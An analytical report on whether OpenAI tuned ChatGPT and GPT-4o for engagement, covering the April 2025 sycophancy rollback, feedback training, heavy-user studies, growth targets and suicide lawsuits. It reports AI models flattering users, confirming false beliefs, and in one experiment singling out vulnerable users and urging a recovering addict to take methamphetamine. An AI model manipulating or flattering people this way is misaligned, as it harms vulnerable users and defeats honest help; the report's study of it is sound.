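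In one version of the experiment, only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation. The chatbot learned to recognize them and behaved normally with everyone else. It encouraged one such user, who was recovering from addiction, to take methamphetamine. Using another model to filter the training data helped in some settings but backfired in others by making the manipulation subtler.

Emmett Shear, OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, has warned of similar results. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that a model which cheats on a mathematics reward merely produces bad solutions, whereas one that learns from user metrics "will TRY TO HACK OUR MINDS". The experiment is a poor model of April 2025 because its whole reward was user feedback, with no primary signal to oppose it, and because its model singled out a vulnerable few, while HH flattered people generally. But it does show that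 a good average rating can hide serious harm to a minority, which is a problem for any company that judges a model by the average result of an A/B test.

### Does flattery bring people back?

The experiments so far have measured what people approve of. Return rates would have favoured a flattering model only if flattery also makes people come back.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. They also ran experiments in which people received either flattering or franker responses about a conflict with someone else. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. A longer version, published in *Science* in 2026, covers three experiments with 2,405 participants. Participants who got the flattering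 responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses as better, trusted the chatbot more and were about 13% more willing to use it again.

The random assignment makes this good evidence that flattery caused the difference. But the researchers only asked people, shortly after the exchange, what they intended to do, and did not track whether they came back later. Employees said that HH did bring users back more often, but it differed from the other candidates in many ways, so its return rate doesn't isolate the effect of flattery. Together, the two pieces of evidence make it likely that flattery raised return rates, at least in the short run.

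Choosing HH cannot have made it sycophantic, because its training was finished before the test began. The choice could only expose hundreds of millions of people to HH and encourage engineers to reuse its training method. It is also unclear whether return rates decided the choice, since users also preferred HH's answers.

Lambert wrote that OpenAI's A/B tests measure "engagement time", but this is his gloss. Neither OpenAI's postmortems nor the four employees mentioned minutes spent.

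### The system prompt

OpenAI ruled out one suspected cause of the sycophancy, a line in the system prompt that told ChatGPT to match the user's "vibe". For a few days in April, the system prompt had seemed to be the cause.

A copy of a ChatGPT prompt on a code-sharing site, *gpt4o tasks and automation 03272025* (2025), supports the correction, though it is a weak source because nobody has verified it. The copy is dated 27 March 2025 and already contains the vibe line. It also instructs ChatGPT to ask relevant questions and, if natural, to continue with casual conversation. In the April prompt that Willison quotes, the same sentence no longer includes the request for relevant questions. If the copy is genuine, OpenAI had made this part of the prompt slightly less pushy by the time HH came out, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the prompt had caused the April jump.

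By OpenAI's account, the new prompt quickly reduced much of the harm. This doesn't show that the old prompt was to blame, because an instruction can restrain a habit that came from training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, doubted that instructions could do more than restrain such a habit. He told Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, that telling a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist, told Goldman that a full solution would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

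### Memory and tone

OpenAI wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Mowshowitz expected an effect because memory gives a chatbot information about which answers a person would find flattering. The effect would be hard to measure before a launch because, as Lambert pointed out, the company would need to invent test users with realistic histories and could hardly cover the full range of real ones.

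According to The Decoder, former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin said that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to flatter people because users were extremely sensitive to honest analysis of their personality. On this account, the flattery was deliberate, but it was meant to avoid upsetting people rather than to increase usage. Parakhin had worked for OpenAI's partner, not OpenAI, and his claim conflicts with OpenAI's description of the flattery as an unintended side effect, so it deserves less weight than testimony from people who trained the model.

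A change in tone could have contributed to the sycophancy even without user feedback. In its first explanation, OpenAI wrote that the update included adjustments to make the default personality "feel more intuitive and effective". For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate warmer versions of answers. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals' on tasks that included factual and medical questions. They were also more likely to confirm a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Models trained in the same way to be cold did not become less reliable, so the cause was probably the warmth and not the extra training.

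A team that only wanted a friendlier chatbot could therefore have ended up with a more sycophantic one. Whether this happened in April is unknown, because OpenAI has not explained how it adjusted the personality or what the model was like before the thumbs reward took effect.

### Admitted, reported and conjectured

| Route | Best evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs ratings as an extra reward | OpenAI's postmortem of 2 May 2025 | Admitted as a likely contributor |
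| Memory | The same postmortem | Admitted for some cases, not as a general cause |
| Training on head-to-head choices (LUPO) | People involved in training, through Schechner and colleagues | Reported |
| Growth in daily users as a reason to keep LUPO | One person's "wow" bump, and engineers' continued reliance on user signals | The growth is reported; its role as the reason is conjecture |
| Return rates in choosing HH | Four employees, through Hill and Valentino-DeVries | The test result is reported; its weight in the choice is conjecture |
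| A warmer personality | OpenAI's stated aim, and Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment | The aim is admitted; the effect in April is conjecture |
| The "vibe" line in the system prompt | McLaughlin's early remark about the system message | OpenAI has ruled it out |
| Return rates or time spent as a training reward | None from inside OpenAI | Conjecture |

The direct cause was most likely training on what users liked, measured by thumbs ratings and probably also by head-to-head choices. Lambert reports that people who train model behaviour weren't thinking about retention, which is compatible with this explanation because they could produce a flattering model by following users' judgements. The critics' phrase "optimizing for engagement" is wrong if it means that OpenAI is known to have rewarded GPT-4o for keeping people in the app. It is more defensible as a description of the company's choices,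 because a method that did little for science or reasoning scores stayed in use while daily users rose, and a model that people returned to more often won the test. The published evidence doesn't show how much those usage numbers influenced anyone's decisions.

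## OpenAI's growth targets and model choices after the rollback

After the April rollback, OpenAI promised more caution but also wanted ChatGPT to keep growing. From August 2025, the two aims often conflicted. Usage numbers come up in most of the decisions that followed, usually as a reason for managers to redirect staff. There is less evidence that they changed how a model behaved.

### What OpenAI said it measures

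On 4 August 2025, OpenAI told users in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that its goal "isn't to hold your attention". It said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. It also said it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

The return rate is the easiest to count of the things OpenAI said it cares about. OpenAI didn't explain how it finds out whether people have done what they came for. It could ask them or have another model judge their conversations, but both are harder than counting visits.

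OpenAI said it looks at both daily and monthly return rates, but not which matters more. The choice makes a large difference. If one person asks ChatGPT about lab results once a month and another talks to it for five hours every night, a monthly rate counts them equally, while a daily rate counts the second person about thirty times as often.

This policy is sometimes called "healthy engagement." That phrase doesn't appear in OpenAI's August statement, which has a passage on "healthy use." Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in November that the company describes its aim as "healthy engagement." Neither phrase comes with a threshold beyond which use stops being healthy.

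OpenAI announced one feature that discourages long sessions. After someone has chatted for a while, they see a pop-up suggesting a break, which they can dismiss by choosing "Keep chatting". The pop-up is part of the product's interface and doesn't change the model itself. The statement as a whole is good evidence that OpenAI watches return rates, but it contains nothing about how the company chooses between candidate models.

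### The studies of heavy users

OpenAI already had reason to worry about ChatGPT's heaviest users. On 21 March 2025, about five weeks before the sycophantic update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab announced two joint studies in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. A pop-up survey in November 2024 drew 4,076 responses, 2,333 from the random sample and 1,743 from power users. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority in either group did. People chose whether to answer, so the responses may not represent either group well.

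The researchers also ran automated classifiers over conversations, which let them count emotional cues without anyone reading the text. Such cues were rare in most power users' conversations, but for a small number of people, more than half of their conversations contained them. The team warned that effects on so few people may not be noticeable in a platform-wide average.

The second study was a randomized trial with GPT-4o, reported in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The results cover the 981 who finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three tasks (personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice),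 making nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning excessive or compulsive use.

Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, but the heaviest user averaged almost 28. After accounting for initial scores, age and gender, the study found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the month, socialized less, and reported more dependence and more problematic use.

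This does not show that heavy use caused the harm, because the researchers did not randomize time spent. Participants chose how long to continue beyond five minutes, and people whose lives were getting worse may have talked to ChatGPT more. Phang and colleagues found slight evidence of this, since people who socialized less at the start later used the chatbot slightly more. Adjusting for initial scores helps, but it can't account for events during the study, such as a break-up in the second week. The researchers also first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of use, so the baseline already includes any early effect.

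The relationship was also modest, with a correlation of −0.22 between time spent and the change in socializing, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change between people. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less over the month, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. To test whether heavy use does harm, researchers would have to cap or extend people's time at random.

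The team randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT with an engaging voice, a neutral voice or text. People with the engaging voice used it for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. The gap between voice and text is hard to interpret because speaking may take longer than typing. The smaller gap between the two voices suggests that a chatbot's manner can affect how long people use it.

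For the same amount of time spent, people who used either voice reported less loneliness and dependence than people who used text. But voice also led people to spend more time, and this comparison leaves out any effects of that extra time.

The finding on heavy users was a warning for OpenAI even though it did not prove cause. Someone who becomes dependent on ChatGPT and opens it every day raises the daily return rate, whether the chatbot made them dependent or they were already in trouble when they started using it. A company that judges models by that rate will therefore count the daily visits of some of its worst-off users as a sign of success.

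### GPT-4o leaves and comes back

In the same week as the August statement, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. The company called the new model "less effusively agreeable", according to a Wall Street Journal report by Schechner and colleagues that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. They also quoted Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose lab worked with Common Sense Media to compare the two models. She said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

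Switching to GPT-5 would have been an odd choice if OpenAI had cared only about keeping people attached to ChatGPT. But GPT-5 was also the company's new flagship and replaced several older models at once, so the switch doesn't show how much usage OpenAI was willing to give up for safety.

Users protested immediately. *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Three days after the launch, Altman said the company would bring GPT-4o back and that it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models people depended on. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

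Usage numbers probably didn't drive this reversal, since Turley said soon afterwards that usage had been growing without GPT-4o. OpenAI may have restored the model only for subscribers because it feared they would cancel, but that is a guess. The protest is enough to explain the decision. It changed who could use GPT-4o but didn't change either model.

### The October "Code Orange"

OpenAI declared two "code oranges" in 2025. According to the report that Low reposted, the first came in the spring, when the company put more resources into understanding and reducing sycophancy, and the second came in October, when it told staff to speed up ChatGPT's growth.

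Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the October announcement based on accounts from four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. Turley wrote to all staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

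That month OpenAI also published figures on users in distress. In a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company said an October update had cut the share of answers that fell short of its mental health guidelines by 65%. Psychiatrists and other professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since studies suggest that between 5% and 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

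An active-user target is almost useless for detecting harm on this scale. If all 560,000 people had stopped using ChatGPT, its weekly total would have fallen by less than 0.1 percent. The target creates no incentive to harm them, but a manager who watched only that number couldn't tell whether an update had helped them or made things worse.

The Code Orange is the clearest case since the rollback of managers setting a usage target for ChatGPT. Turley asked for more users and linked the target to the model's character, saying that the current version, which OpenAI had made safer, was failing to win users over. An engineer who read this could reasonably conclude that the next version should be warmer.

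But the reporters don't describe what staff did in response, and OpenAI was already moving that way. In mid-October Altman announced on social media that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", which Hill and Valentino-DeVries took to mean that ChatGPT could be a friend again. He was at least partly responding to complaints that GPT-5 was cold. On this evidence the 5% goal was a priority, but the direction in which it pushed the model is inferred from Turley's message.

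### The December "code red"

On 1 December 2025 Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), citing people familiar with the memo, reports that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and for delays to other work, such as autonomous agents and advertising. He wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable, better at personalization and able to answer a wider range of questions, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*.

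Competition from Google was the main reason. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) reported in *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* that Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million, while visits to ChatGPT's website had fallen in November for the second time that year. Google's new model, Gemini 3, had also overtaken OpenAI's models on LM Arena, a public website where people pick the better of two models' answers to the same question.

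In his memo, Altman went further than the Code Orange and told staff how to improve the model. The first priority, he wrote, was "better use of user signals", and he gave the top of LM Arena as an example of where OpenAI should be. In the report that Low reposted, Schechner and colleagues explain why he might expect user signals to help OpenAI get there. OpenAI had trained early versions of GPT-4o heavily on users' choices between two answers (the method staff called LUPO), and when it put one of them on LM Arena anonymously, the model did far better than expected. One person who worked on the model said that with this kind of data "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score".

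LM Arena rankings measure which responses people prefer, not how much they use a chatbot. If Altman had mentioned only LM Arena, the memo would be evidence that OpenAI was trying to please people, but it wouldn't connect that effort to a usage number.

Schechner and colleagues also report that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on user signals and could now benefit from the advantage, a large rise in engagement as measured by daily active users. This makes it more plausible that growth in daily users was one reason OpenAI kept training on people's choices. But the reporters are paraphrasing Altman's view, and the words they quote from the memo mention neither daily users nor return rates.

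OpenAI's executives played down the code red. Fortune (2025) reported that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, described it as something many businesses do from time to time to sharpen their focus. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that GPT-5.2, released that month, had been in development for months and that its timing was not directly related to the code red, though the extra resources had helped.

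Her account fits how long it takes to build a model, and it means GPT-5.2 is poor evidence of what the memo changed. Schechner and colleagues report that executives overruled some employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it. As in April, managers released a model over internal objections, but here the employees wanted more time, and there is no report that managers based the decision on a user metric.

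The growth push may also have affected staff who worked on safety. A February 2026 press report, reposted online as *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, covered the move of Vallone, OpenAI's head of model policy research, to its competitor Anthropic. Two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. This second-hand description of one person's job is consistent with a conflict between OpenAI's growth and safety goals, but it doesn't identify any decision about a model.

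### User feedback in later training

Whether the call for "better use of user signals" repeated April's mistake depends on how OpenAI used those signals afterwards. The company has said several times that it changed its approach. In its August statement, it said it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving how it measures usefulness over the long term. It later told Schechner and colleagues that it had adjusted its training to keep feedback signals from becoming too powerful. In December, a spokeswoman said OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing so that it can make ChatGPT warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable".

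These assurances are compatible with the memo. A company can use feedback more cautiously than it did in April and still want to get more out of it. They are also hard to assess, because OpenAI gave no weights or test results with them. The covariance formula from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows why the size of the adjustment matters. Training initially makes a model less sycophantic only if

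$$w < \frac{-\operatorname{Cov}(s,r_{\text{primary}})}{\operatorname{Cov}(s,r_{\text{user}})}$$

where $w$ is again the weight on user feedback and $s$ marks answers that endorse the user's belief. (This assumes that the primary reward discourages such answers and that user feedback encourages them.) Take invented values of −0.02 for the first covariance and 0.10 for the second. The threshold is then 0.2. A company that cuts the weight from 0.5 to 0.3 has made a real reduction, but its training still pushes the model towards flattery, only more slowly.

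A company can also change the feedback. It could discard ratings of answers about the user's own work or character, or ask experts to check a sample and correct for flattery. Either method would reduce the second covariance and raise the threshold, so the company could safely give feedback more weight. This could fairly be called "better use of user signals". Altman may have meant something like it, or he may have wanted more of the data that had made GPT-4o popular.

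Feedback apparently still shapes ChatGPT. Turley said in March 2026 that the effect of feedback-based updates shows up in retention. That is a weaker claim than saying OpenAI trains for retention, but it does mean that the people who run ChatGPT can see which kinds of update bring users back.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February. Altman had told users in an October 2025 livestream that paying adults would keep access, at least for now. He also said that some users loved the model and that it was harming others.

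OpenAI said it was retiring the model because traffic had dwindled, with only 0.1% of users still choosing it each day. According to a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, people briefed on the decision said that OpenAI officials in internal meetings cited the difficulty of containing the model's potential for harm and their preference for moving users to safer alternatives. By then a California judge had ruled that 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT should be consolidated, and the plaintiffs' lawyers claimed credit for the retirement.

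Both reasons can be true, but the traffic figure is weaker evidence of low demand than it looks because OpenAI had made GPT-4o hard to reach. Only people who paid at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If one user in twenty pays, then 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who had the choice. That 0.1% could still be hundreds of thousands of people a day. More than 20,000 people signed petitions about the model.

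The same report says that people inside OpenAI credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily active users in 2024 and 2025. If the people briefed are right, OpenAI withdrew the model partly out of caution, but by February doing so meant losing very little usage. The company had faced a harder choice in August, when it removed GPT-4o and gave in to protests within days.

This is also the only step in the sequence where OpenAI itself publicly gave a usage number as a reason for a decision about a model. It cited low usage to justify removing a model.

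### The billion-user target

OpenAI had hoped to reach one billion weekly active users by the end of 2025 but missed the target. The Information's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Dip* put the figure at 910 million in early 2026, about 9% short. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had also missed several monthly sales targets and was still struggling with subscriber cancellations.

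The Information's account of the shortfall links usage to the model's personality more directly than any earlier report. It attributes the slowdown to the release of GPT-5, which users found colder than GPT-4o and less of an improvement than they had expected. OpenAI's leaders then told investors that growth had picked up in 2026 because of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had a warmer personality and were better at workplace tasks.

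Growth slowed after OpenAI released a less warm chatbot. Turley told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and set a target for daily users. OpenAI then released warmer models, and its leaders credited them with reviving growth. Together with the Code Orange, these events are the best evidence since the rollback that a usage metric changed a model. If OpenAI made the models warmer to help meet the target, the metric influenced how ChatGPT spoke to people, even if usage was never a reward in training.

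The public record lacks evidence of why OpenAI made the later models warmer. Thousands of people had complained about GPT-5's tone, and the company could have acted on those complaints without consulting engagement metrics. The leaders' explanation is also less reliable than a test result. They were speaking to investors, who want to hear that a company knows how to grow, and the updates had changed both personality and performance. OpenAI had also launched a new image generator in December, which may have brought people back. An A/B test of two versions that differed only in warmth would isolate its effect. OpenAI is well placed to run one, but its leaders, as reported, didn't mention such a test when they made their claim.

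A model can be warm without flattering users. Experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that training a model to be warmer tends to make it more sycophantic, but OpenAI said it had learned to avoid this. A company that tests for sycophancy before each release also has some chance of catching it.

OpenAI may come to depend less on how often people chat. In 2026 Calcalist's *“Code red”: OpenAI rethinks its all-things-AI strategy* cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company planned to shift its focus away from the consumer market and towards coding tools and business customers. Businesses pay for finished work and gain little from an employee's attachment to a chatbot. However, The Information reported that OpenAI was still circulating ChatGPT's weekly user count internally in July 2026.

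## What the lawsuits against OpenAI allege and what has been established

Beginning in August 2025, bereaved families, other users and then state governments sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's design. They allege that the company built GPT-4o to make people depend on it and removed safeguards because they cut conversations short, which goes beyond what OpenAI employees have told reporters. The court papers contain detailed evidence of what ChatGPT wrote to people, but much less of why OpenAI designed it that way. Much of the evidence about OpenAI's motives comes from public documents that can be read in more than one way.

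### The Raine complaint

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August 2025 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their claims include wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Strict liability makes a company responsible for a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

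In October the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, filed a longer version, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*. They write that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, came to confide in it, and by March 2025 was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day with it. He died on 11 April. They also allege that OpenAI's systems tracked this usage and flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations or notified his parents. If so, OpenAI could have recognized that Adam was in trouble from the kind of data companies normally use to measure a product's popularity.

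The lawyers argue that OpenAI chose several features of GPT-4o to make users more dependent and lengthen their sessions. One is memory, which OpenAI turned on by default and described as a way to make ChatGPT more helpful. The lawyers say ChatGPT used it to build a profile of Adam and keep him engaged. But memory also helps people plan a holiday or write a thesis, so we can't tell from the feature alone why OpenAI added it.

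Another is humanlike warmth, including constant validation and phrases such as "I'm here for you". The lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing HH, the update it began releasing 13 days after Adam died, so the admission doesn't apply to any version he used. Altman's complaint about the late-March version would support the lawyers' case better, but that version was in use for only the last two weeks of Adam's life.

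The lawyers also point to the way ChatGPT kept conversations going, for example by adding "I'm here if you want to talk more". Anyone with the chat logs can count how many answers end with an invitation to continue, but can't tell from them where the habit came from. OpenAI might have rewarded longer conversations, but the model could also have learned it from users' ratings or from example answers that people wrote to sound kind. The unverified March 2025 system prompt's instruction to ask relevant questions would, if authentic, be more direct evidence of a deliberate choice.

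### The rules on self-harm

The complaint's best-documented claim is that OpenAI changed its rules for conversations about suicide. Edelson PC quotes three sets of published rules:

- In its guidelines of July 2022, OpenAI told ChatGPT to answer requests for inappropriate content with a refusal such as "I can't answer that". Self-harm was on the list of inappropriate content.
- On 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, it published the first Model Spec. In conversations about mental health, ChatGPT was to let people feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources. It "should not change or quit the conversation".
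- In a revision of 12 February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off the list of disallowed content and put it in a section on taking extra care in risky situations. The rules still prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm.

*News Alert* (2025), a press summary from the family's side, said that OpenAI had dismantled safeguards twice, "both times to increase user engagement". Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told TIME (2025) that it was an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". The documents show that OpenAI changed its rules, but none of the passages the lawyers quote gives engagement as the reason.

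Another plausible reason is unrelated to usage. OpenAI could have wanted ChatGPT to keep talking to a person in crisis and steer them towards help, because a flat refusal may leave them feeling more alone. The lawyers reply that safer options existed. They cite clinicians who recommended in September 2025 that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by immediately saying it isn't human and directing the person to someone they trust or a crisis line. They also note that ChatGPT already refuses outright when people ask for copyrighted text. Both points help show that the design was unsafe, but neither shows that OpenAI chose it to raise usage.

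The lawyers also say the 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide, but the definition they reproduce is narrower, covering content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. A teenager who writes that life feels meaningless is not asking for such content. The change in 2024 may therefore have been smaller than the lawyers claim.

The plaintiffs link the February 2025 revision to a surge in Adam's use, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. But they also say ChatGPT was already giving him dangerous information in January. Nor does the date OpenAI published a rule show when it trained the model to follow it. With one user and no comparison, the timing is weak evidence that the new wording caused the surge.

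### Claims without a document

The complaint's most direct allegation about a usage metric is that OpenAI came to see refusals as a disruption that "shortened overall platform activity". Edelson PC gives no source for it. An internal analysis showing that refusals reduced session length, if one exists, would be among the most important documents in the case.

The lawyers also allege that after May 2024 OpenAI's internal reports and tests showed a sharp rise in conversations involving mental health crises. They make this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something plaintiffs believe but don't know first-hand. In the next paragraph they refer to "its internal data showing a brewing crisis" without that qualification, so anyone quoting only the second passage could mistake a belief for a documented fact.

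The plaintiffs also reproduce the October 2025 post in which Altman promised a ChatGPT that could act like a friend. They argue that it shows OpenAI still put engagement ahead of safety. But Altman wrote that ChatGPT should do this "only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing". A defendant's denial proves little, but the post does not admit that engagement was the motive.

Some of the complaint's better-sourced material suggests that OpenAI was responding to competitive pressure rather than trying to increase engagement. Citing press reports, the lawyers say Altman moved GPT-4o's launch to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. Rushing a launch this way can produce an unsafe model even if no one considers how often users return.

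The lawyers also note that GPT-4o scored 100% on a self-harm test that used single prompts, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it in conversations with several turns. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". If safeguards weaken as a conversation grows, a feature that lengthens conversations exposes more people to the weaker safeguards, even if its designers only meant to make ChatGPT more pleasant.

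The amended complaint dates from October 2025, before The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal published their investigations. The lawyers couldn't use the four employees' account of how return rates figured in the choice of HH, or the reports on training with head-to-head choices. This reporting is better evidence that usage numbers influenced models than anything the lawyers quote about engagement. But it concerns flattery and general popularity, and doesn't explain why OpenAI changed its self-harm rules.

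### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the complaint on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but argued that a full reading of his chats shows ChatGPT did not cause it, according to Claims Journal (2025). The company wrote that Adam had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

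The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also argued Adam had broken its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around its safety filters. PC Gamer, drawing on The Guardian, quotes the company's claim that his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. OpenAI also invoked Section 230, a US law that protects online services from many claims over content that others provide, and said GPT-4o had passed mental health testing before release, according to a press report reposted on 1001rss as *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

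OpenAI can cite the 100 referrals as evidence that a safeguard worked, but to the Raines they suggest that ChatGPT repeatedly detected danger while the conversation went on. The family's lawyers also dispute the argument about misuse, saying ChatGPT often gave no warning, even in a first exchange.

OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint included selective portions of Adam's chats that needed more context. It had submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, so the public couldn't read them. In an update of 17 December, OpenAI wrote that the family wanted to keep only a select portion sealed and that the company would follow the court's decision. Fuller transcripts would help settle what ChatGPT told Adam and how often it warned him, but they wouldn't show how OpenAI chose the model he was talking to.

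OpenAI's reported defences mostly concern cause, responsibility and legal immunity, and they would apply in much the same way even if the company had chosen every feature for its effect on usage.

### Later cases and the California proceeding

In November 2025 seven more people or families asked to have their cases handled together with the Raines'. Four of the cases concern deaths. In the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Lee Irwin sued over harm to themselves. Irwin's suit, *Jacob Lee Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025), alleges that OpenAI made ChatGPT addictive and sycophantic.

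On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted the request to join the cases and recommended San Francisco as the site (*Order Re*, 2026). The order covers 12 cases, though press reports often say 13. The petitioners had included a thirteenth, brought by Taylor Rose Knowlton, on a list they emailed to the court, but Murphy left it out because he had received no sign that they had given proper notice. OpenAI supported joining the cases. Matthew Raine and First County Bank opposed it. The bank represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, who was killed by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg.

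Murphy found the cases complex enough to coordinate. Coordination is a way of managing similar cases and does not decide whether the claims are true. He paused the cases until a new judge took over, and in the meantime barred motions about discovery and further challenges to the complaints. The parties still had to negotiate in good faith over unresolved discovery questions. Through discovery, the petitioners expected to obtain terabytes of company data and question OpenAI's staff under oath. A/B test results and records of launch decisions could supply evidence the complaints lack.

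Some of the filings in the twelve cases repeat the same text, so the cases should not be counted as independent confirmations of an engagement motive. In the petition published with the order, the lawyers describe GPT-4o's harmful features, including "algorithmic insistence on multi-turn engagement", in the same words as the Raine complaint. For the Brooks case, Tech Justice Law (2025) likewise repeats the Raine complaint's description of Altman's role. Lawyers routinely reuse text, and many similar injuries could still be strong evidence of a defect. But repeating an inference about OpenAI's intentions in a second complaint doesn't make it more likely to be true if no document supported it in the first.

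Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), filed in June over the death of Alice Carrier, makes the same seven legal claims as the Raines' suit and again alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to encourage engagement. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court. On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that the ongoing Adams case was not enough reason to dismiss the estate's suit, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether GPT-4o caused Adams's death was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the death of her son, Soelberg. He did not rule on either question, or on why OpenAI designed the model as it did.

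### The states' suits

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged dangers (Gold, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it's unsafe for children*). Attorney General James Uthmeier called ChatGPT addictive and said that it "mimics empathy" to get more information from users (AFP, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI, CEO Altman over ChatGPT 'endangering kids, deceiving parents'*). For effects such as lost sleep and falling grades, he cited a study of teenagers who used Character.AI, a competitor, which is at best indirect evidence about ChatGPT and is not evidence of OpenAI's aims.

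Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that they alleged OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports that they also alleged the company weakened safeguards to prioritize revenue. Revenue is a different objective from engagement, since long conversations also cost OpenAI money.

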